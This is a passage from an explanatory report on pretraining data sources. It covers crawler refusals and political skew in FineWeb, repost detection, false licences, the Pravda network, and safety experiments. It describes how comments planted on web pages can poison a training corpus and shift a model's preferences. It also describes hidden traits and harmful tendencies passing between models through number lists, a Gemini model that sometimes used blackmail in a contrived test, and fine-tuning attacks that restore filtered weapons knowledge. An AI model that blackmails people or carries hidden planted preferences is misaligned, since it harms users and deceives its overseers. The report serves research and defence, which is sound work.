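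The difference between left and right depends on how the researchers measured politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used scores for 15,200 websites, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. GPTBot was blocked by 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience, 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. Partisan sites blocked crawlers less often than balanced ones by both measures, so that finding is firmer than the gap between left and right. The left–right gap in MBFC's labels may be partly because more of its right-leaning outlets have low accuracy ratings, and such outlets seldom block crawlers.

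Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar pattern when they compared news sites by reliability. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Both studies took their labels from MBFC, so neither independently confirms the other's judgement of which sites are reliable.

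Some sites also refuse crawlers at the server, which returns an error instead of the page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting home pages under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. They were refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites when they used the name ClaudeBot, and by 18.0% and 10.2% when they used Anthropic-AI. The gap between the two groups in what a crawler can fetch may therefore be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest.

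Blocking also affects some developers more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers blocked most AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing deals. A company that can pay to license these newspapers may have a more balanced corpus than a university that relies on Common Crawl.

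### Changes in the FineWeb corpus

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites' refusals to be crawled should gradually change the corpora developers build from it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this change in FineWeb by comparing text from 2020 and 2025. Text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of tokens. Strongly right-leaning text rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and strongly left-leaning text from 18.9% to 22.4%.

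Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not state what total these percentages are based on. The partisan figures are probably shares of the text from sites with a political rating, since strongly partisan sites cannot plausibly supply 47% of all the English text in FineWeb. The figures for factual reporting are more likely to be shares of the whole corpus, since reliable outlets surely supply more than 0.26% of the text from news sites.

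The totals are also inconsistent. Using the audience-based scores, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that partisan text rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of about 12%. Yet in their discussion they give increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right between the periods before and after 2023. Averages over two periods would normally differ less than the first and last years do, but here the difference is several times larger. Both sets of figures show a rise in the partisan share, but they differ on its size.

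Refusals could account for a rise of the smaller size. If 18.5% of balanced sites and about 7% of partisan ones disappeared from a corpus that was 27.7% partisan, the partisan share would become

$$\frac{27.7 \times 0.93}{27.7 \times 0.93 + 72.3 \times 0.815} \approx 30.4\%$$

This is close to the 31.0% observed. But the calculation assumes that sites that refuse crawlers supply as much text as sites that allow them. Other things also changed between 2020 and 2025, including which pages Common Crawl chose to fetch. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the shift.

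Educational quality, as measured by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, did not fall over the same period. The share of FineWeb's text that scored 3 or more rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, even though more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl's crawler is no longer allowed to visit. A developer who watched only these scores would not notice a loss of neutral or accurate news, because the classifier does not measure neutrality or accuracy.

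### What it costs a model to honour refusals

A publisher's refusal normally affects only later crawls, so Common Crawl's archives still contain many pages from sites that now refuse it. Developers can remove these pages. The team behind the Swiss open model Apertus applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to all its web text from 2013 to 2024, according to *Apertus* (2025). They kept text from sites with no robots.txt file available.

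Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effects of this policy. Applying it to FineWeb-Edu removed 8% of the tokens, lowering the share of news and science and raising that of personal blogs. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, each for 100 billion tokens. On ten general tests, the model trained on the full corpus scored an average of 42.5, and the one trained on the reduced corpus scored 42.8.

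The reduced corpus's small overall advantage came from a single test, on which the model trained on it scored 57.5 and the model trained on the full corpus scored 52.2. Each question on that test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. On the other nine tests, the full-corpus model was ahead by about 0.3 points on average. Both this gap and the overall advantage are too small to distinguish from chance with only one training run per corpus.

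Fan and colleagues then removed all text from 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, and the average score again hardly changed. Scores also didn't fall on questions about political claims, for which news should be useful. One reason is that other sites had republished much of the news. After sites that refuse crawlers were removed, the share of documents containing a 50-word match with *New York Times* articles was still about three quarters of its earlier level.

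Honouring sites' refusals led to worse results on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to mislead a model. To test the effect of medical text, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on a further 100 billion, with or without medical sites that refuse crawlers. Including those sites raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on health and science claims. In a shorter version of the experiment, including them slightly lowered the biomedical score, so the benefit may appear only in models with longer training.

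These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so a model could keep the same scores while giving more weight to partisan views. Fan and colleagues did not test for that.

### Whether partisan text changes a model's politics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared which words occur together in partisan and balanced text from FineWeb. In strongly left-leaning text, "transgender" tended to appear with "people" and "rights", and in strongly right-leaning text with "children" and "school". A model that learned more of these associations might describe the same subject differently, but they did not train a model to test this, so their comparison does not prove that a shift in the corpus would shift the model.

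Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave small existing models further training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts, then asked the models for their positions on political statements. The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text they had been trained on. Partisan sources can therefore influence a model's politics when they make up all of its additional training data.

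The change in FineWeb was much smaller. By the audience-based figures, the partisan share rose by 3.3 percentage points. Left-leaning and right-leaning text probably both increased, so their effects might partly cancel out. None of the studies of ratings or blocking described above tests whether such a small change affects a model. Researchers could test this by training two models on FineWeb text from the same year, one with a partisan share of 28% and the other with 31%, and repeating each run several times to measure chance differences.

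The effect of a ratings filter would be easier to detect, because a strict cut-off could remove most right-leaning outlets rather than shift the balance by a few points. Researchers would still have to retest the model after training it to follow instructions, which can also change how it answers political questions.

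## Tests of source labels: reposts, planted text and false licences

Site ratings, like all source filters and labels, are useful only if the text at an address came from the credited source. The recorded source can be wrong in four ways. A site may repost someone else's article under its own name. A visitor may add text to someone else's page. A host may change owners but keep its address and reputation. And someone may attach a licence that the author never granted. In each case, a source filter can work as designed and still keep text that the developer meant to exclude.

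### How software finds reposts

Exact copies are easy to find, but most reposts differ a little from the original, with a new headline or a different menu. Software therefore measures how much two documents overlap. It splits each document into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words, and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of shingles, *A* and *B*:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

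This is the number of shingles that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in at least one.

Suppose a local newspaper writes "the new bridge will open to traffic on Monday morning". The sentence has eight three-word shingles, from "the new bridge" to "on Monday morning". A repost that adds "breaking news" at the start has the same eight and two more, so its similarity to the original is 8/10, or 0.8. The paraphrase "drivers can use the new bridge from Monday morning" has seven shingles and shares only "the new bridge" with the original, so its similarity is 1/14, or about 0.07. A French translation shares no shingles with the original.

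Comparing full sets of shingles for billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash, which Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s for a search engine, replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle, and the software keeps the smallest number for each document. For any two documents, each shingle in their combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents' smallest numbers match only if both contain that shingle. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matches to estimate the similarity. With 112 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 112), or about 0.04.

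To avoid checking every pair of documents, the software divides the numbers into bands and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. With 14 bands of 8 numbers, the chance that it compares two documents is

$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

| Pair of documents | Similarity | Chance of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repost with a new header | 0.80 | 92% |
| Documents that share half their shingles | 0.50 | 5% |
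| Article and a page five times as long that quotes it in full | 0.20 | Below 0.01% |
| Paraphrase | 0.07 | Almost 0 |
| Translation | 0 | 0 |

The method misses paraphrases and translations because it matches wording. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the paraphrase would also remove unrelated reports about the same bridge. Software that compares meaning can match a translation to its original, but it may also match two reporters' separate accounts of one event, which a developer would want to keep.

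Comparing paragraphs helps with long pages that quote an article. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe this approach for a model that covers 34 European languages. Their software marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before, and marked a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. They didn't run it on English because they had too much English text. They ran it on each French and German dataset separately, so it would miss a repost in a different dataset.

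FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual successor. Removing duplicates across all the crawls would have left 58 million, so a model trained on this text would be trained on each article about twice on average.

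### Which copy gives the text its source

Deduplication also determines which source label a text keeps. Keeping the latest copy, as the Olmo 3 developers did, favours reposters. Keeping the copy from the best-rated host would give a dubious text a good source label whenever a respected site reprinted it.

The order of blocklisting and deduplication also matters. Suppose a blocked site publishes a false story and an unlisted blog reposts it. If the developer applies the blocklist first, the blog's copy stays in the corpus. If the developer deduplicates first and keeps the blocked site's copy, the blocklist then removes the only remaining copy.

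A developer could instead delete every copy of any text that appears on a blocked host. But low-rated sites often reprint news agency reports, as Lin and colleagues noted, so this rule would also delete the agencies' own copies. The owner of a blocked site could get an article removed from the corpus by copying it onto the site.

### Text that visitors add to a trusted page

Many pages contain comments by people who have no connection with the site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in comments would reach a training corpus. They replaced the comments in saved pages from Common Crawl with their own, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through extraction software and filters that the Olmo 3 developers had used.

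They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Of the pages with those comments, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed the language checks, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality classifier. Multiplying the last three figures gives 5.5%, so the overall chance is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

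or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The comparison is rough. The 0.13% is an upper limit that an attacker would reach only by posting on every page with comments. In a separate count, 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepts posts without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages without such a form, the limit for open forms would be about 0.03%, less than Wikipedia's share. Moderators and spam protection, which the simulation left out, would reduce it further. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's figure is a share of a filtered corpus. Only about 15% of the Olmo 3 crawl passed the early filters, so planted comments could affect closer to 1% of the remaining documents.

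Host lists cannot stop this kind of planting, because a page's address correctly identifies the site's owner but not who wrote the comments. Quality classifiers are not much better, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words and a page's score depended mostly on the rest of its text. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

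The crawl did not capture automated adverts, because browsers load them separately from the page. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl. Rewriting pages with a language model, as Nvidia did for part of Nemotron-CC, also removes some planted text. About 1% of random character strings survived rewriting, compared with 65% of claims that one company was better than another.

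### Effects before and after instruction tuning

To test whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models on Dolma 3 web text mixed with small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50%. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using conversations without planted text, and repeated the test.

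| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before tuning | After tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

In the largest model, the smallest amount of planted text raised the score by 11 points before instruction tuning but by only 2 points after it. The test used 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, but even the largest was tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in commercial models.

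Even the small percentages also amounted to many planted comments. If each comment had about 50 tokens, the largest model's training data included roughly 10,000 of them at the lowest setting. Graf and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Shifting a model's preferences may take far more text than creating a backdoor, but Graf and colleagues did not test smaller amounts, so the minimum is unknown.

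### Hosts that change hands

Some datasets publish a list of web addresses and leave users to download the pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who bought an expired address on such a list could control what later users downloaded. In the same research, Carlini's team examined malicious edits to Wikipedia, which developers often collect as a trusted source.

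A dataset's publisher can guard against this by listing a checksum for each page, which is a short code calculated from the page's contents. If the page changes, its checksum no longer matches and the page is rejected, even if an honest owner updated it. Common Crawl stores each page's text at the time of the crawl, so later changes don't affect the stored copy. But if an address changes owner, later crawls will store the new owner's pages under the same address, and a rating or blocklist may take months to reflect the change.

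Control can also change without a sale. State Media Monitor, a database that rates the independence of state media, reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to articles from every year, so they labelled Voice of America's older articles as state-controlled too. Under these ratings, controlled outlets supplied 93% of English state media pages in the latest crawl they studied, compared with 82% under the 2022 ratings. A developer who uses ratings should therefore label each page with its outlet's rating at the time of publication.

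### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly repost other people's text. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* counts 5.8 million articles on 87 sites and reports that most come from Telegram channels and others from Russian state media. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number of sites at 150. A blocklist of official state media would miss these copies. The claims can also spread to better-known sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites.

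Some researchers believe that the network is meant to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". A chatbot could learn the network's claims in training or find them through a web search while answering a question. A company can fix the search problem immediately by blocking the sites, but removing something a model has learned is much harder.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for evidence that Pravda pages reach language models through their training data. Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl. The researchers could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text older than most of them.

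They did get the model to reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. But they could not get the model to reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so text in the crawl did not always end up in the model in a form they could detect. Reciting an article also doesn't prove that a model would repeat its claims when answering questions. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda text "will almost certainly skew" future models goes further than these tests support.

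The evidence that state media can influence a model through training is stronger. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found state-coordinated media in open training corpora and ran pretraining experiments. According to Li and colleagues, further training on Chinese state-coordinated text made models more favourable to the Chinese government. This shows that influencing a model through training is possible, but not that the Pravda network has done so.

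Most tests of the Pravda network have used finished chatbots. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that report for not publishing all its questions and for including in its count answers that identified a claim as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from two countries to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning or as one side of conflicting reports.

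Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was "data voids", topics on which reliable sites have published little, rather than grooming. But the two explanations are compatible, since a propaganda network could deliberately fill such gaps. Citations are also a poor test of training, because a model can repeat a claim it has learned without citing anything. Every chatbot could search the web and decide when to do so (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"*), so the study could not separate what the models had learned in training from what they had found online.

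Later studies also point to search, but their findings on data voids conflict. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. The researchers chose topics with little mainstream coverage, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use.

In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain them. Only 1% of the citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state sources. At least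 in search, openly labelled state media seems to be a larger problem than laundered copies.

To separate the two routes, researchers would have to test models with search turned off, ideally two models trained on the same corpus, one with the Pravda pages and one without. None of these studies did that for the Pravda network.

Without waiting for such evidence, Bergmanis and colleagues blocked the network's sites and others under EU sanctions, but they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian text. They then sorted the text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of Russian documents. They argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, leaving mostly one view on the web. But the filter deletes text by topic, whether or not it is propaganda, so it would also remove independent journalism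 about the war. They have not tested whether the filter made the model less biased.

### False licences

A licence is difficult to check from a document's text, so a developer has to decide whose statement of the licence to trust. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe building an eight-terabyte corpus of public domain and openly licensed text. To avoid "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a false licence, they accepted a source only if they were confident that the rights holder had supplied the licence. They therefore excluded OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and existing collections of YouTube transcripts and Hacker News posts.

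Kandpal and colleagues chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand to avoid videos that users had re-uploaded under an open licence. They also searched 52 web crawls for pages with Creative Commons markers. Because the licence may cover only a photograph on the page, they manually checked the 1,000 hosts with the most text and kept those where it covered everything. This source filter makes the labels more reliable but loses openly licensed pages on smaller hosts. They acknowledge that some wrongly labelled text probably remains.

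They also warn against relying on the licence of a whole dataset. FineWeb's open licence, for example, covers the collection but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their rights.

Two audits in 2026 traced licences from datasets to models to applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined material labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse if copies include the licence text and a copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 27.6% of models trained on datasets with complete notices preserved those notices, and only 5.8% of applications preserved the notices of the models they used.

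Much of the same group published a second audit in July, so the two are not independent. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had one 88.8% of the time. The problem is concentrated in a few popular datasets, including The Pile, which has no declared licence and reaches 2,139 applications.

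Among chains where every item had a licence, permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Every category with stronger conditions survived in fewer than 7%. Share-alike licences, which require adapted versions to keep the same terms, survived in only 4.7%. Habit may explain much of this difference, because a developer who gives every project a permissive licence will match a permissive dataset by accident but lose the conditions of any other.

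Licence labels are clearly unsafe as a filter. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, so a developer who accepted every dataset with that label would have accepted all of them. The July audit covers only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. A changed label is also not necessarily a breach of the law, since courts are still deciding when training requires permission.

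### Defences against laundering

No single defence deals with all four failures.

| Defence | Reposts | Planted comments | Changed hosts | False licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating parts of a page | No | Yes | No | Only if the licence covers one part |
| Tracing the earliest copy | Often | No | No | Sometimes |
| Signed provenance | If the original has a signature | If the signature excludes comments | If the new owner lacks the old key | Shows only who made the claim |
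| Content checks | If the text looks bad | If the text looks bad | If the text looks bad | No |

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could separate comments from the main text, then delete them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag newly added comments. These measures address the weakness in host lists, but Graf and colleagues did not test them. Deleting all comments would also remove useful corrections, and on a question-and-answer site the visitors' posts are the main text.

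Tracing the earliest copy is hard because a crawl records when the crawler fetched a page, which may be long after publication. Suppose a small blog publishes an article and a popular site reposts it the same month. If the crawler has a 20% chance each month of fetching the blog's page and a 90% chance of fetching the repost, it will fetch the repost in an earlier month than the original 78% of the time, and the original in an earlier month 2% of the time. Publication dates in the page would help, but reposters can change them and extraction software often loses them.

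With signed provenance, a publisher uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to a text. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. A repost could then carry proof of its origin, and the new owner of a host could not sign as the old one without the old owner's key. But a signature does not show that a text is true or that the signer wrote it. Developers would also have to check signatures before extraction, because extraction changes the text. Rejecting all unsigned pages would exclude most of the web.

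Content checks on trusted hosts do not depend on the source label, but they can produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 pages on trusted hosts contains planted text, and a check flags 80% of those pages and 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 pages, it would flag 80 with planted text and about 5,000 without. A developer with plenty of English text could delete all the flagged pages and lose little. In a language with few pages, someone who reads the language would have to review the flagged ones. Checks may also be most needed in these languages, because a few outlets can supply a large share of the pages. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus.

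## Safety experiments: hidden traits in model-written text and dangerous knowledge

Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, such as the rewritten web pages in Nemotron-CC. The source of this text is the model that wrote it and any instructions it was following. Experiments since 2025 show that this source can affect the trained model even when the text looks harmless. Other experiments study the reverse problem, where respectable scientific papers contain knowledge that a developer does not want a model to have.

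### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions those preferences. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe and repeat their design in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

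One copy of a model, the teacher, gets a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) telling it, for example, that it loves pandas. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and software discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining answers, and the researchers ask it to name its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such instructions. Cloud and colleagues also used program code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and found that students picked up harmful tendencies as well as preferences.

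In the replication, each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and the students trained on 10,000 of those that passed the filter. The animal result appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The effect was stronger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a pro-Trump teacher.

A better content filter might not have helped. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda teacher's lists from the control teacher's. Given one list from each teacher, it would pick out the panda teacher's 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A developer who filtered with it would discard almost as much clean text as affected text.

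The effect was far from universal. Ministral 8B, another open model, showed almost none. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Chess moves passed on preferences more weakly than numbers did. Limiting the teacher to single digits strengthened the effect, although the researchers had expected a smaller range of numbers to carry less of a hidden signal.

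### Why the teacher and student need the same starting model

A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a small change Δ<sub>T</sub> to a model's parameters produces the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to each parameter. The student starts from the original parameters and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is Δ<sub>S</sub> = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where η is the step size, so

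$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument does not apply to a model with different parameters, because that model has a different *J*. It also covers only one small step, and it does not explain the experiments with system prompts, which leave the teacher's parameters unchanged.

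Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for those findings. They measured the average change the system prompt made to the teacher's internal activity. This change is a steering vector, a list of numbers that can produce the trait when added to a model's activity. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activity in a similar direction, and cancelling that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it was writing, students acquired almost none of the preference.

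This account also predicts which traits students learn. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated favourite animal, and students did not learn those four preferences.

The number lists carry a statistical trace of the trait. Adding a model's own steering vector made the model better at predicting the lists it had written under the matching prompt, but vectors were much less reliable on another model's lists. A developer looking for the trace this way would need the model that wrote the text and a guess about the trait, and could not get either from the text.

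### Limits on subliminal learning

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). LoRA leaves each original matrix of parameters *W*<sub>0</sub> fixed and learns two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences passed from teacher to student best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training adjusted every parameter. They also gave students of a wolf-loving teacher either Qwen's standard system prompt ("You are Qwen…") or one naming ChatGPT, then measured how often the students mentioned wolves. The choice of prompt affected the results, even though neither prompt mentioned animals.

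| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A developer who tested a student under the wrong prompt could therefore miss a very strong preference.

Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, but researchers have not settled which conditions it needs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about the training settings. It concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, though there is decent evidence that similar effects can transfer between different models. In some text experiments, training only the first layer was enough to pass on a trait, but *Subliminal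 Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that this did not pass on a preference for pandas in a model that also processes images.

A model can pass on skills as well as preferences through the text it writes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count the letters in words, then had it answer ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's score of 26.6%.

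Pretraining starts from random parameters and adjusts all of them, so these results give little reason to expect subliminal learning from chatbot text in a web crawl. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from a related model. Even then, it is unclear how far the LoRA result applies to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses.

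### Behaviour that passes between different models

A model can also pick up behaviour from a teacher with a different starting point. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, studied two unwanted behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test.

The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 project. Both behaviours persisted when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers came from the Olmo dataset, which other companies' models had written. The two Gemini models had different starting parameters, so the researchers count the persistence between them as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause.

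They then changed only part of the training data: the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, for date confusion, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play, for blackmail. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The model apparently still learned the behaviour from the remaining Gemini answers, perhaps from milder examples that the filter missed, while the replacement answers gave it examples of a different way to respond.

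A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on which model wrote the answers. Knowing the teacher model therefore helps with some behaviours but not others. For behaviours that do depend on the teacher, a developer needs to be able to replace its answers, not just delete the suspicious ones.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Knowing who wrote a text is of little use for filtering out dangerous knowledge. Biologists publish research on viruses for good reasons, such as making vaccines, but some of it could also help someone make a weapon, and a filter that favours reputable publishers would keep it.

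In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a content filter could remove such knowledge before a model learned it. They used a language model to extract about 6,000 key terms from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, according to a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining text. A milder version sent such documents to a classifier and dropped only those it judged to be about the sensitive topics. They applied this version only in the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

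The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they used versions that were harder to answer with such shortcuts. In one version, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent decline in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

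The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. That is less than a thousandth of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could use more. They think finding enough suitable text would be harder, since WMDP and its training texts cost over $200,000 to make.

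Models trained on filtered data still did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, prevented this. None of the defences tested stopped an attack that combined further training with a passage in the prompt.

Most of the documents that the filters removed from the last stage of training came from Semantic Scholar, a large collection of academic papers. Dropping the entire collection would have removed those documents, but also all its papers on chemistry, history and computer science. The content filters made many mistakes, though. For example, they removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic.

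At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

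Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the unfiltered model also had less knowledge to remove.

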